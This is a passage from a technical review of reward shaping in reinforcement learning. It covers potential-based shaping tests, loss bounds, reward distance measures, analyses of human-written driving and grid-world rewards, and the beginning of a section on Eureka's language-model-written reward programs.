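They tested the methods on the 8×8 DoorKey grid, with a bonus that shrank each time the agent returned to a square within an episode. An agent could still gain by waiting around, because repeat visits also earned a bonus. At γ = 0.995, agents without a bonus failed to learn and used almost all of the 640 steps allowed. With the largest bonus, agents learned to finish in an average of 62 steps when the bonus was unconverted, 51 when the program took the bonuses back at the end of the episode, and 38 when it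 took them back after ten steps.

Those two converted versions also subtracted the average bonus from each individual bonus. Without this, the version with the final penalty failed to learn at all. Steady bonuses followed by one large penalty can teach an agent that the end of an episode is bad, even though the goal is there.

Under this result, generated code can even include a per-step bonus, as long as the program keeps a running total, adjusted for discounting, and subtracts it when the episode ends, including at a time limit. Without a time limit, a robot that keeps the key forever would never have its bonuses subtracted. The final subtraction can be far larger than the task's reward of 1. If a robot carried the key for a whole 640-step episode at 0.02 per step, with γ = 0.99, the program would subtract about 1,200.

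### Correcting a bonus action by action

This growth caused problems in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very sparse rewards. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the final penalty can reach the order of 10¹⁹ in the longest episodes, which last 4,500 steps. Agents trained with that penalty learned to stand still and never scored. Subtracting each bonus one step after giving it worked better, but not as well as leaving the bonus unconverted. When the bonus was faded out, agents did well at first, but their performance declined as the bonus approached zero halfway through training and never recovered.

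The 2025 paper proposes a method called ADOPS, which changes a bonus only when it would alter the choice of action. The agent keeps separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus. Let V_E and Q_E be the estimated values of the state and of the action under the task reward, and V_I the value of a state under the bonus F. The method calculates

Ω = V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′) − F,

the change that would make the action exactly as good as the current policy once the bonus counts. If the action is worse than the current policy under the task reward, the method adds Ω minus a tiny amount, but only if this lowers the bonus. If the action is at least as good, it adds Ω, but only if this raises the bonus.

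Suppose the agent currently pushes forward, which is worth 0.80. Turning left is worth 0.75 but brings a bonus of 0.1, with no other bonuses to come, so its total would be 0.85. Here Ω is −0.05, so the method cuts the bonus to just under 0.05. The total for turning left falls to just under 0.80, and pushing forward remains the better choice.

ADOPS does not require episodes to end and lets the total bonus depend on what the agent does, so it can accept terms outside the potential form. For example, a bonus equal to the task reward is harmless because it doubles every return, but the methods that take bonuses back would cancel it. The guarantee instead assumes accurate value estimates and a learning algorithm that settles only on "stable" policies. A policy is unstable if changing one action in one state gives a policy that the agent would strictly prefer under any mixture of the two.

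In *Montezuma's Revenge*, all three versions of ADOPS outperformed fading and the methods that take bonuses back. The version that phases in the correction during training also scored significantly higher than the unconverted bonus (p = 0.038, 20 runs each). ADOPS doesn't work with a reward program that returns only the sum of task reward and bonus, because the agent has to estimate the value of each separately.

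### Rewriting the program between training rounds

Some systems have a language model rewrite the reward program after each round of training. This resembles a changing potential, but Devlin and Kudenko's theorem applies only if every version adds a difference of potentials to the task reward. The optimal policies are then the same in every round. If the rewrite happens mid-episode, the new version must also subtract the old version's potential for the state the agent is leaving.

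Even then, the agent may not converge if the potential keeps changing in response to its own learning. Adamczyk and colleagues studied a potential equal to η times the agent's current estimate of a state's value, so the potential changes with each training update. For agents that store values in a table, they proved that learning converges to the right ranking of actions when η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005. In tests on 40 Atari games, the best η overall was about 2, which is above the limit for any discount factor.

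Agents that learn from stored experience may reuse rewards computed by an earlier program. Bahrpeyma notes that recomputing the potentials of both states in a stored step with the current program restores the potential-based form, but if only the arrival state's potential is updated, the potentials no longer cancel.

If the versions of a reward program are not potential-based, replacing one with another does not make the bonus potential-based. Suppose successive programs give the robot 0.02, 0.015 and 0.012 per step for carrying the key. The bonus shrinks each time but stays above the threshold of 0.0101, so keeping the key is the best policy even in the last round.

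Bahrpeyma points out that policy invariance is undefined for programs that replace the task reward, as Eureka's do, unless an explicit construction relates the new reward to the original.

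## How to test a reward program against the theory

A tester first has to know whether a reward program adds to the task reward or replaces it. The tester then subtracts the task reward and checks whether the remainder is a discounted difference of potentials. If it isn't, the tester works out how much the program could reduce task return.

### Finding the task reward

Bahrpeyma sorts methods into four classes by what they do to the task reward. A method may add a term to it, replace it, reassign it (for example by spreading a final score over the steps that led to it), or leave it alone and guide the agent another way. If a program adds a term and takes the environment's reward as an input, as those in Wang and colleagues' study do, the tester gets F by subtracting that input from the output.

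To test a program that replaces the task reward, the tester must choose a reference reward R and define F as the program's output minus R. The choice of R can determine whether the program passes. Suppose a program for a robot arm returns minus the distance from the hand to its target at every step, and the benchmark's human-written reward does the same. If R is the human-written reward, F is zero and the program passes. If R is instead 1 for touching the target and 0 otherwise, F varies with the distance at every step, and the program fails. The pass shows only that the program matches the human-written reward, which may describe the task poorly.

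A replacement may also use a different scale. A program that gives 10 at the goal and nothing elsewhere has the same optimal policies as a task reward R that gives 1 at the goal, but subtracting R leaves 9 at the goal, which no potential produces. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats two rewards as equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a potential-form term. The tester may subtract any positive multiple of R, which in this example is 10R.

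### Looking for a potential

A potential-based shaping reward depends only on the current state and the next state, not on the action. So if a program gives different shaping rewards to two actions that lead from the same state to the same next state, it fails the test.

The quickest way to find Φ is to look at a step that changes nothing, such as walking into a wall in DoorKey. The next state s′ is then s itself, so a potential-form term has to satisfy

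F(s, s) = γΦ(s) − Φ(s) = −(1 − γ)Φ(s), and therefore Φ(s) = −F(s, s)/(1 − γ).

The tester can work out the whole potential from one such waiting step in each state. The tester sets Φ to zero in the end states, calculates γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each remaining transition, and compares the result with the program's output.

The bonus for carrying the key gives 0.02 on each step that begins with the key in the robot's hand. Waiting without the key earns nothing, so Φ = 0 in that state. Waiting with the key earns 0.02, so with γ = 0.99, Φ = −0.02/(1 − 0.99) = −2. Picking up the key should then earn 0.99 × (−2) − 0 = −1.98, but the program gives 0, so the bonus fails the test. The table applies the same test to other terms.

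| Shaping term (γ = 0.99) | Φ implied by waiting | Where the check succeeds or fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 on each step that begins with the key | −2 with the key, 0 without | Fails: picking up the key should earn −1.98 and earns 0 |
| 0.2 once, for the first pickup | 0 everywhere | Fails: the pickup should earn 0 and earns 0.2 |
| Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ = 2 while carrying the key | 0 everywhere | Fails: the pickup should earn 0 and earns 2 |
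| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with the same Φ | 2 with the key, 0 without | Passes: the pickup earns 1.98 and the step into the goal −2 |
| −0.02 on every step | 2 everywhere except at the goal | Fails at the goal: the last step should earn −2 and earns −0.02 |

One argument applies to both the second and third rows. A potential-form term subtracts a little reward for each step the agent waits in a state of positive potential. If a program outputs zero for waiting in every state, its potential can only be zero everywhere, so it passes only if its output is always zero. A program that rewards progress but outputs zero for standing still therefore fails.

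The waiting check is a special case of comparing paths. An agent that waits and then moves from s to s′ ends up in the same place, after the same number of steps, as one that moves first and then waits. A potential-form term must give both the same discounted total:

F(s, s) + γF(s, s′) = F(s, s′) + γF(s′, s′).

The tester can use this equation to check a transition without calculating Φ. With the key bonus, waiting and then picking up the key earns nothing, while picking it up and then waiting earns 0.99 × 0.02, so the two sides of the equation differ.

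Some states cannot stay the same from one step to the next, such as when a ball is in flight or when the program reads a step counter, which makes the counter part of the state. The tester can then compare other pairs of two-step paths with the same start and end, such as up-then-right and right-then-up in a grid. Jenner and colleagues call such a pair a diamond. They prove that if any two steps out of a state can each be followed by one more step to a common state, a term that gives equal totals on every diamond has the potential form. DoorKey doesn't meet this condition. If the robot picks up the key on one path and turns left on the other, one more step on each path cannot bring them to the same state. In tasks like this, the tester needs waiting steps or longer paths.

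### Why a per-step bonus has to be constant

Many reward programs contain terms that depend on a single state, such as the current distance to a target. The waiting check gives a general result for them. Suppose the bonus is g(s), a function of the state in which the step begins, and states s and s′ can both persist for a step. Waiting gives Φ(s) = −g(s)/(1 − γ), and likewise for s′. The bonus for moving from s to s′ must then satisfy

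g(s) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [g(s) − γg(s′)]/(1 − γ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and cancelling g(s) leaves g(s′) = g(s). If the bonus depends on the state where the step ends, the left side starts as g(s′) and the result is the same. The bonus cannot change along any transition, so if the transitions connect all the states, it must be the same in every state.

A tester can sometimes judge a reward term from the program's inputs alone. A function that receives only the current state, and stores nothing from earlier steps, cannot calculate the difference between two potentials. Unless its output is constant, the term fails the test in any connected task whose states can persist from one step to the next, even if the quantity it measures is sensible and its weight is small.

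Even a constant bonus passes the test only if the task never ends. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as using a constant potential of −c/(1 − γ), and that this potential breaks the terminal condition in tasks that end. The bonus on the last step would have to be c/(1 − γ), the value of receiving c forever, to satisfy the condition.

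The common penalty for each step shows how this can matter. Suppose that a grid contains lava, which ends the episode with no task reward, and that the program subtracts 0.02 per step to encourage the robot to move quickly. If the goal is 60 steps away, the task reward is worth 0.55 and the penalties add up to about 0.91, for a total of −0.35. Stepping into lava next to the robot gives a total of −0.02, so it is the better choice. With a penalty of 0.005, the goal is worth about 0.33 and the robot should walk there. If reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode, the penalty does no harm at either size, because it only gives the robot more reason to take the quickest route.

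### The residual

When no potential fits exactly, the tester can subtract the best-fitting one and study the residual. The best fit depends on the purpose. Jenner and colleagues prove that, once the tester has chosen a weight for each transition, any reward splits in exactly one way into a potential-form part and a residual with the smallest possible weighted sum of squares. To limit the possible loss, the tester should instead choose the potential that leaves the residual in the narrowest range.

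A potential that fits less well can still show what a bonus does. For the key bonus, the waiting check gave a potential of −2 while the robot has the key. Subtracting that potential's shaping term removes the bonus on all the carrying steps, but leaves a residual of 1.98 for picking up the key and −1.98 for reaching the goal with it. The subtracted term cannot affect the order of policies, so the per-step bonus ranks them the same way as a one-time reward of 1.98 for the pickup and a one-time penalty of 1.98 at the goal. The penalty is larger than the task reward of 1, so the robot does better by not finishing. For a bonus of size b, the penalty is 99b, which is less than the task reward if b is below 1/99, the same threshold found earlier by adding up the bonuses.

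The plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) leaves a simpler residual, a per-step bonus of (1 − γ)Φ(s′). This bonus depends on only one state, so by the result above, no other potential can account for it unless Φ is constant. If Φ ranges from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.99, the bonus is at most 0.01 per step, but an agent that stays in the best state forever collects a discounted total of 1, as much as the task reward at the goal.

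### How much a failing term can cost

The range of the residual limits the damage. Suppose it always lies between m and M, where m is at most zero and M at least zero, and let w = M − m be the width of this interval. Compare a policy π* that is optimal for the task reward with a policy π that is optimal for the shaped reward. Apart from an amount that is the same for both policies, each one's shaped return is its task return plus its discounted total of residuals. The shaped return of π is at least as high as that of π*, so

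(task return of π*) − (task return of π) ≤ (residual total of π) − (residual total of π*).

The residual total of π is at most M + γM + γ²M + …, which adds up to M/(1 − γ). The residual total of π* is at least m/(1 − γ). The loss in task return is therefore at most

(M − m)/(1 − γ) = w/(1 − γ).

The interval has to include zero because an episode may end, after which the agent collects nothing. If every residual lay between 0.01 and 0.02, for example, an interval with those endpoints would exclude zero, and the two sums would no longer be correct limits.

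With γ = 0.99 and a width of 0.001, the loss is at most 0.1. The best task return for a robot 20 steps from the goal is 0.83, so a policy that is optimal for the shaped reward gets at least 0.73. If every episode ends within 50 steps, each sum has at most 50 terms, and the loss is at most about 0.04.

The bound is much less informative for the key bonus. The residual with no potential subtracted lies between 0 and b, and the best potential only reduces the width of that range to 0.99b. At b = 0.02 the bound is 1.98, more than the whole task reward. At b = 0.005 it is about 0.5, although the true loss is zero. A small value of w/(1 − γ) therefore rules out serious harm from a program, but a large value doesn't show that the program is harmful.

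This bound is the tightest possible from w and γ alone. Suppose an agent chooses between a task reward of 1.99 that ends the episode at once and a room with no task reward but a residual of 0.02 per step forever. The room is worth 2 under the shaped reward, so the agent enters it and loses 1.99 in task reward, just under the bound of 2.

Knowing how often the agent can collect a term can tighten the bound on the loss. A milestone bonus of 0.2 has a width of 0.2, which gives a bound of 20. But the agent receives the bonus only once per episode, so the residual totals of two policies differ by at most 0.2, and the loss is at most 0.2. If a designer leaves out the discount factor and uses a plain difference, with a potential between 0 and h, the width is (1 − γ)h and the loss is at most h. Keeping the potential small compared with the task reward therefore limits the loss.

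### Other changes that keep the best policies

The key bonus of 0.005 is harmless although it fails the test. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe every change of reward that leaves the optimal policies of a given environment the same. A new reward R₂ qualifies if there is some function Ψ of the state for which

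E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal under the old reward. Ψ is the best return available from each state under R₂. The condition therefore amounts to solving the shaped task and checking that the same actions come out best.

Suppose a robot has the key and stands one step from the goal. With a bonus of 0.005, moving into the goal is worth 1.005, while waiting for a step and then moving is worth 0.005 + 0.99 × 1.005, or just under 1, so moving is still the only optimal action. With a bonus of 0.02, moving is worth 1.02 and keeping the key forever is worth 2. Equality now holds for waiting, which was not optimal under the task reward, so the condition fails. This result agrees with the earlier threshold, but the tester has to solve the task to get it. That is easy in a small grid, but in a robot simulator it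 usually means training an agent, which may not find the optimum.

One kind of change, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, meets the condition and needs no solving. The reward for each possible next state may change as long as the average for each state and action stays the same. The term that gave the robot in the wind 1 when blown left and −1 when blown right is an example. Rewards on transitions that never occur may also change freely.

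A program that passes in this way may fail when the environment changes. If the wind blows left 60% of the time when the robot takes one action and 50% when it takes another, the first action earns 0.2 more on average. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every state and action whose outcome probabilities differ between two environments, a redistribution that is harmless in the first environment can produce any average reward in the second. The potential form doesn't have this weakness, because its terms cancel along every path.

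### Measures that remove potentials automatically

Researchers who learn rewards from human data also need to know whether two rewards differ in substance, so they have built distance measures that ignore differences of the potential-based form. A tester can use such a measure to find how far a program's full output is from the task reward, without finding a potential by hand.

The first of these measures, EPIC, comes from Gleave and colleagues. It converts each reward to a standard version,

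C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. Suppose R contains a potential-form term. The step into s′ then earns γΦ(s′), while a step out of s′ earns −Φ(s′), which the formula multiplies by γ, so the two cancel. The same happens to Φ(s). What is left is γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S′)], which *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls residual shaping. It is the same number for every transition, and it is zero if S and S′ come from the same distribution. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards and reports √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Correlation ignores scale, so the tester doesn't have to search for the right multiple of R.

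The random draws are a problem because they can pair states that never follow each other, such as a robot in one corner of the grid and the same robot in the opposite corner a step later. A reward program will return a number for such a jump, but its author never meant it to handle one. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) makes the same criticism of EPIC for evaluating learned rewards outside the data they learned from. It proposes a measure, DARD, that draws next states from the environment's transitions. Jenner and colleagues object that DARD still uses some transitions outside the data, and that its conversion can change a reward by more than a potential-form term. Their standard version, the residual with the smallest sum of squares, uses only possible transitions.

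*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) also removes S′-redistribution. One of its methods picks any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and calculates V(s), the return that this policy earns from each state under the reward R. It then replaces R with the average of R − V(s) + γV(s′) over the possible next states. Adding a potential-form term to R lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the potential cancels. The method does this for both rewards being compared, rescales the results to the same size, and measures the distance between them. This distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss relative to the range of task returns. If the distance is large, there is guaranteed to be some pair of policies for which following the wrong reward causes a large loss.

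On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, this method's distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. With different ways of measuring size and distance, the correlation for EPIC's standard version fell to 0.052.

These measures suit ranking better than a pass-or-fail test. In a simulated arm with continuous movement, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a copy of itself plus a random potential-form term. The true distance was 0, but the estimate from samples was about 0.90. A reward that added a second target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38 and the negative of the original 1.71. The order was right, but someone who saw only the 0.90 could not have told that the term was harmless. A tester who can run the program on chosen states gets a sharper answer by checking transitions directly. Requiring two rewards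 to order all policies the same way is also stricter than requiring them to have the same best policy. The key bonus of 0.005 is harmless, but its distance is positive because it changes the order, for instance by ranking a robot that keeps the key forever above one that never picks it up.

### What a pass leaves open

A pass covers only the transitions that the tester checked. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to exploit this. In a maze where an agent has to go round a wall to reach a goal, Mirage matches the true reward except near one distant state, where it gives more than the goal does. With transitions sampled from an agent that moved at random, the EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017, smaller than for any of the four learned rewards in the comparison. With samples from an expert, it was 0.00005. Yet agents trained on Mirage had an average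 true return of −30.4, against −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. Mixing the expert's transitions with the random ones raised the distance to 0.397, because the mixed samples included paths that went round the wall and then strayed from the goal. Testers can find such cases more easily in a reward program, because the conditions in the code show which cases to try.

Also, passing the test only shows that a reward term preserves the optimal policies, and a real training run may end far from one. Müller and Kudenko showed how much adding the same constant to the potential of every non-terminal state can affect learning, even though it cannot change the optimal policy. On a first visit to a state, Q-learning raises its estimate of an action only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ) times the initial estimate, and the added constant can move all the shaped rewards above or below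 that threshold.

In the grid world, the potential was based on the exact number of moves to the goal, so it was a perfect guide. The experiments used initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1 with several shifts. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, agents learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when the shift matched the initial estimate. Otherwise, they didn't improve at all. When the reward was instead −1 per step, even the matching shift failed in some runs. That shift made most potentials strongly negative, and running out of time set the potential to zero, so agents received a large positive reward for timing out. Some kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out.

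The effect also appeared with neural networks. In Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed as the potential. Agents solved the task reliably only with a shift that added 0 or 1 to the reward of each ordinary step. They did best with 1, which corresponds to lowering every potential by 100. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole, agents learned faster with shifts of zero or below than without shaping, but had almost no success with shifts above zero.

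The discount factor can also make a good potential misleading early in training. Suppose a potential rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 48 moves to a goal, and γ is 0.95. A move towards the goal earns 0.95(Φ + 1/48) − Φ, which is negative once Φ exceeds about 0.40. For more than half of the route, each correct move before the last therefore brings a small penalty. A move away from the goal brings a larger penalty, so the actions are still ranked correctly. But an agent whose value estimates start at zero will at first prefer untried actions to a correct one that has already brought a penalty. Müller and Kudenko avoided this by using potentials that grow exponentially towards the goal.

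Finally, a reward that works in the training environment doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, and its behaviour doesn't reveal the mistake until A becomes unreachable and it heads for C, the worst outcome. A test that compares only the best policies in one simulator would miss this error, but checking for the potential form would find it because the two rewards differ by more than a potential. Even with the correct reward, an agent may have learned a route that works in only one layout. In the maze experiments, policies trained with the wall in its original position ran into it when the researchers moved it.

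## Human-written driving rewards as a baseline

A language model that writes faulty shaping terms may only be making the same mistakes people make. The best evidence on how people write reward functions comes from research on self-driving cars. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined the reward functions in 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving.

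### How the review identified shaping

The reviewers took every such paper they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues and added six from venues that focus more on driving. They arbitrarily picked ten as "focus papers" and tried to find the exact reward, discount factor, step length and ending conditions for each. Only one paper gave all of these, so the reviewers wrote to the other nine papers' authors.

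They also had to decide which terms were shaping, which was often unclear from the papers. They treated a term as part of the task if it measured a desired outcome, such as arriving or not colliding, and as shaping if it rewarded a particular way of driving. They concede that this distinction is subjective. For instance, a reward for keeping to the right may be shaping in one US state and part of the task in another, where the law requires it. They were confident that 13 of the 19 publications used shaping and that 4 did not, and considered the other 2 arguable.

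Eight of the 13 were focus papers. None of the eight separated shaping from the task reward, and none discussed policy invariance or any other guarantee. Two acknowledged using shaping, but only one, *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues, 2018), mentioned a drawback.

### Which of the terms have the potential form

Knox and colleagues did not test for the potential form, so 13 is not a count of violations. But their appendix gives the formulas for all ten focus papers, which is enough for a rough test. The test compares two cars that start in the same state and reach the same later state after the same number of steps. One drives normally. The other makes a detour, such as changing lanes and changing back, and goes slightly faster to make up for it. A potential-form term must give both cars the same discounted total. The table applies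 this test to one shaping term from each of the eight papers.

| Behaviour | Reward in the code | Effect of a detour |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the opposite lane (CARLA, a driving simulator) | −2 times the change in overlap | None without discounting, since leaving the lane returns the penalty |
| Entering the opposite lane (CIRL, a driving system) | −100 on every step with any overlap | A loss that grows with the time spent there |
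| Changing lanes | −0.01 per change | A loss of 0.02 for changing and returning |
| Overtaking | 0.5 per car overtaken | A gain of 0.5 each time the car drops back and overtakes again |
| Steering | −0.5 times the squared angle, every step | A loss for every swerve |
| Keeping away from other cars | More reward for more distance, every step | A loss for coming close, with no refund for moving away |
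| Leaving the planned path | −0.25 per metre of distance, every step | A loss that grows with the time spent off the path |
| Leaving the middle of the road (Jaritz and colleagues) | −speed times distance, every step | A loss that grows with the distance driven off-centre |

All eight terms fail, but the CARLA term comes close to passing because it is a difference of potentials that lacks only the discount factor. If γ was 0.99, as the simulator's first author thinks, the missing factor lowers the car's reward by at most 0.02 per step in the opposite lane, while driving at 60 km/h earns about 1.7 per step. If the drive ends in the opposite lane, the car also keeps the penalty of 2. The CIRL term discourages the same behaviour but is far from the potential form. The reviewers' criterion rightly counts both terms as shaping, because it depends on what a term rewards and not on how the code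 computes it.

### A reward for the middle of the road

Jaritz and colleagues trained an agent to drive in a rally video game. A race is scored only at the end of the track, which is too rare a signal to learn from, so they needed a reward for every frame. They first tried one that other researchers had used, the car's speed v times the cosine of α, the angle between the car and the road. This did not stop the car from sliding along the guard rail, since the rail runs parallel to the road. They therefore subtracted d, the distance from the middle of the road:

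R = v(cos α − d).

A car that points along the road now earns v(1 − d) per frame. In the middle of a bend at 70 km/h, it earns 70. Suppose the best racing line takes it towards the inside, where d is 0.2, and lets it drive at 80 km/h. It gets through the bend sooner but earns only 64 per frame, and would have to reach 87.5 km/h to match the 70 it earns in the middle. The agent discounts rewards ten seconds away by about 95%, so it mostly maximises what it earns per frame over the next few seconds, which makes the middle of the road the better choice.

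The trained cars did behave this way. Jaritz and colleagues report that the cars did not take turns on the inside. They attribute this to the network being poor at looking ahead and the car always steering to stay in the middle of the road, but they did not measure how much each contributed.

They compared rewards on a single track. With the original reward, cars averaged 106.3 km/h and hit something 9.2 times per kilometre. With the distance term, they averaged 91.4 km/h and had 2.3 hits per kilometre. Whether the term did harm therefore depends on the task reward, which nobody had written down. A racing team might accept more hits in exchange for the speed, but a passenger wouldn't. Another version penalised distance only when the car was off the road, leaving the driver free to use the road's full width. It also reduced hits, but by less than the other two distance penalties they tried,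 perhaps because a penalty that is constant across the road gives the learning algorithm less information to learn from.

A designer could keep the guidance without penalising the racing line by using −d as a potential. The car would then lose reward for moving away from the middle and regain it, adjusted for discounting, on the way back.

### Crashing or staying parked

To find out whether driving rewards match what people want, Knox and colleagues compared two simple trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone would prefer the second. The researchers added up the undiscounted rewards for both trips in nine of the ten focus papers, leaving out the tenth because collisions seem to be impossible in it. In seven of the nine, the trip that ended in a crash earned more total reward.

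The CARLA reward shows why. It gives 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed, and subtracts small penalties for collision damage and for leaving the lane. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway at 60 km/h earns 500 for distance and 3 for speed, and loses 2 for ending up in the wrong lane. Wrecking the car completely subtracts another 0.00002. Its return is 501, while the parked car's is 0.

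The seven rewards that failed did so because they combine a large reward for speed or progress with a small penalty for collisions. All seven also contain shaping, and the two that passed do not, but the printed calculations don't support blaming the shaping terms. Without the terms in the table above, the crash still earns more than parking in all seven cases. Some of these terms even favour the parked car. The lane penalty in the CARLA reward, for instance, lowers the return from the crash by 2.

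A reward for speed could also count as shaping, since speed is only a means of arriving. If the task reward were 1 for arriving safely and nothing else, the speed terms would be part of the shaping reward F and would be responsible for the result. The papers don't specify the task reward, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the speed terms are shaping.

It also compares only two trips, and neither has to be optimal. Arriving safely earns 1,003 under the CARLA reward, twice as much as crashing, so an agent that could drive perfectly would still do so. The ranking matters for an agent that can't be sure of arriving, because this reward makes setting off better than staying put even if every trip ends in a crash halfway.

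Knox and colleagues therefore asked how much risk the two remaining rewards would tolerate. One of them, for crossing an intersection, gives 1 for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per time step. By their estimates, a successful crossing earns 0.8, a crash −10.1, and waiting until time runs out −1. If p is the probability of success, driving and waiting are equally good when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

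which gives p = 0.835, or about five successes per crash. Each crossing is only about 20 metres long, so this reward favours driving even if the car crashes every 110 metres. The other reward tolerates a crash about every kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the rate the reviewers estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Neither reward contains shaping. Potential-form terms would not have helped, because they preserve the optimal policies of the task reward, including its tolerance for crashes. The journal version, *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2023), adds that all ten focus rewards leave out at least one outcome that its authors consider necessary, such as fuel use or the passengers' experience.

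### Experts tuning rewards by trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had adjusted the terms or weights until the trained agent drove acceptably. Booth and colleagues studied this process in a setting where they knew the task reward.

In one study, 30 people with research experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning trained an agent in a small grid called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. The experts had about 55 minutes to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The available algorithms could learn from the score alone, but 97% of the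 experts shaped the reward.

Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether that policy scored as well as the best policy for the task. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners.

One expert ranked the agent's states from best to worst and set rewards to match: 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and −1 for being both. The optimal policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance in this grid. The agent earns 0.3 per step on the way there, 1 per step for about ten steps of eating, and −1 per step on the way back, when it is both hungry and thirsty. The trip averages about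 0.13 per step (3.7 over 28 steps), even if the agent never gets thirsty on the way to the food. Staying at the water earns 0.3 per step, or 0.17 if the agent is thirsty a tenth of the time. The expert had ranked the states without adding up the rewards along a path. Of all the experts, 83% ranked states this way, and 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate.

The study's interface let rewards depend only on the current state, which ruled out useful potential-form shaping. Any bonus for not being thirsty was therefore a per-step bonus, though such a bonus could still be harmless. Another expert's rewards were −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two and 1 for being neither. They left the best behaviour unchanged when food and water were in neighbouring corners. When food and water were in opposite corners, the best policy under these rewards was to remain hungry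 but not thirsty. The term fails the test for the potential form in both layouts.

Trial and error also fitted rewards to particular algorithms. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts. Fifteen of them had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, they trained agents on 5,196 rewards with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and ranked the rewards by the agents' scores under each. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. For 107 of the experts' rewards, the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. A successful training run is therefore weak evidence that a reward will work with other settings, and the same may be true when a system such as Eureka automates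 the trial and error. However, all of these results come from one simple grid world, and the experts had only an hour.

### Later evidence on human practice

Experts also find it hard to judge a reward by reading it. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 practitioners to choose the better reward from pairs based on those in the Hungry Thirsty study. They chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. When they also saw a score for how closely each reward's ranking of example trips matched an expert's, they were right at least 93% of the time. In tasks that never end, potential-form terms don't affect this score if the trips being compared start from the same state or mix of states.

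In a follow-up by Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a spacecraft. Agents landed on the pad 20% of the time when practitioners chose the weights without the score and 63% of the time when they chose them with it. The groups had only five and six members, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even with the score, participants changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it.

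Later reviews of driving rewards describe similar habits but do not repeat the 2021 count or test whether the rewards have the potential form. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, find that many designers measure progress by speed or distance travelled, so a car can earn the reward while driving away from its destination. This is worse than the bicycle reward, which the bicycle could earn only by approaching the goal some of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that designers still reward cars for staying near the centre of the lane, and warns that combining this reward with safety rewards can teach a car to follow slow traffic indefinitely. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, still describe trial and error as common among experts.

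## Eureka: reward programs chosen by a task score

Eureka automates the trial and error that human experts use to tune rewards. A language model writes a batch of reward programs, and the system trains an agent on each. The program whose agent does best on a separate task score becomes the starting point for the next batch. Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated robot tasks and printed 15 of its programs, which show what kinds of terms the model writes.

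### Writing, training and selecting

The language model, GPT-4, receives a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that calculates the robot's observations. The prompt contains instructions to write a Python function that uses only variables from the simulated environment. It also includes a suggestion to bring quantities to a common scale with exponentials, but nothing about potentials.

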